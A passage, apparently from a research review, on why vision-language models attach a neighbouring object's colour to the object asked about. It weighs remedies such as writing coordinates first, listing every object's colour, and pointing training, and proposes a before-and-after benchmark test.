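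A question about one small blue cube usually doesn't require a full list. A model could write only the cube's coordinates and then its colour. This would take little computation, but it would help only if the model found the right cube. If the position ID was wrong, the model would write the wrong coordinates and report the colour it found there.

None of these studies measured how often a VLM gave an object its neighbour's colour before and after the remedy. Xu and colleagues came closest by having models list every object's colour first, which reduced InternVL3's misbinding but badly disrupted LLaVA-1.5. To test whether looking at one place at a time prevents misbinding in photographs, researchers could run Xu and colleagues' benchmark on a model before and after pointing training, with both the usual traces and the version that puts coordinates last.
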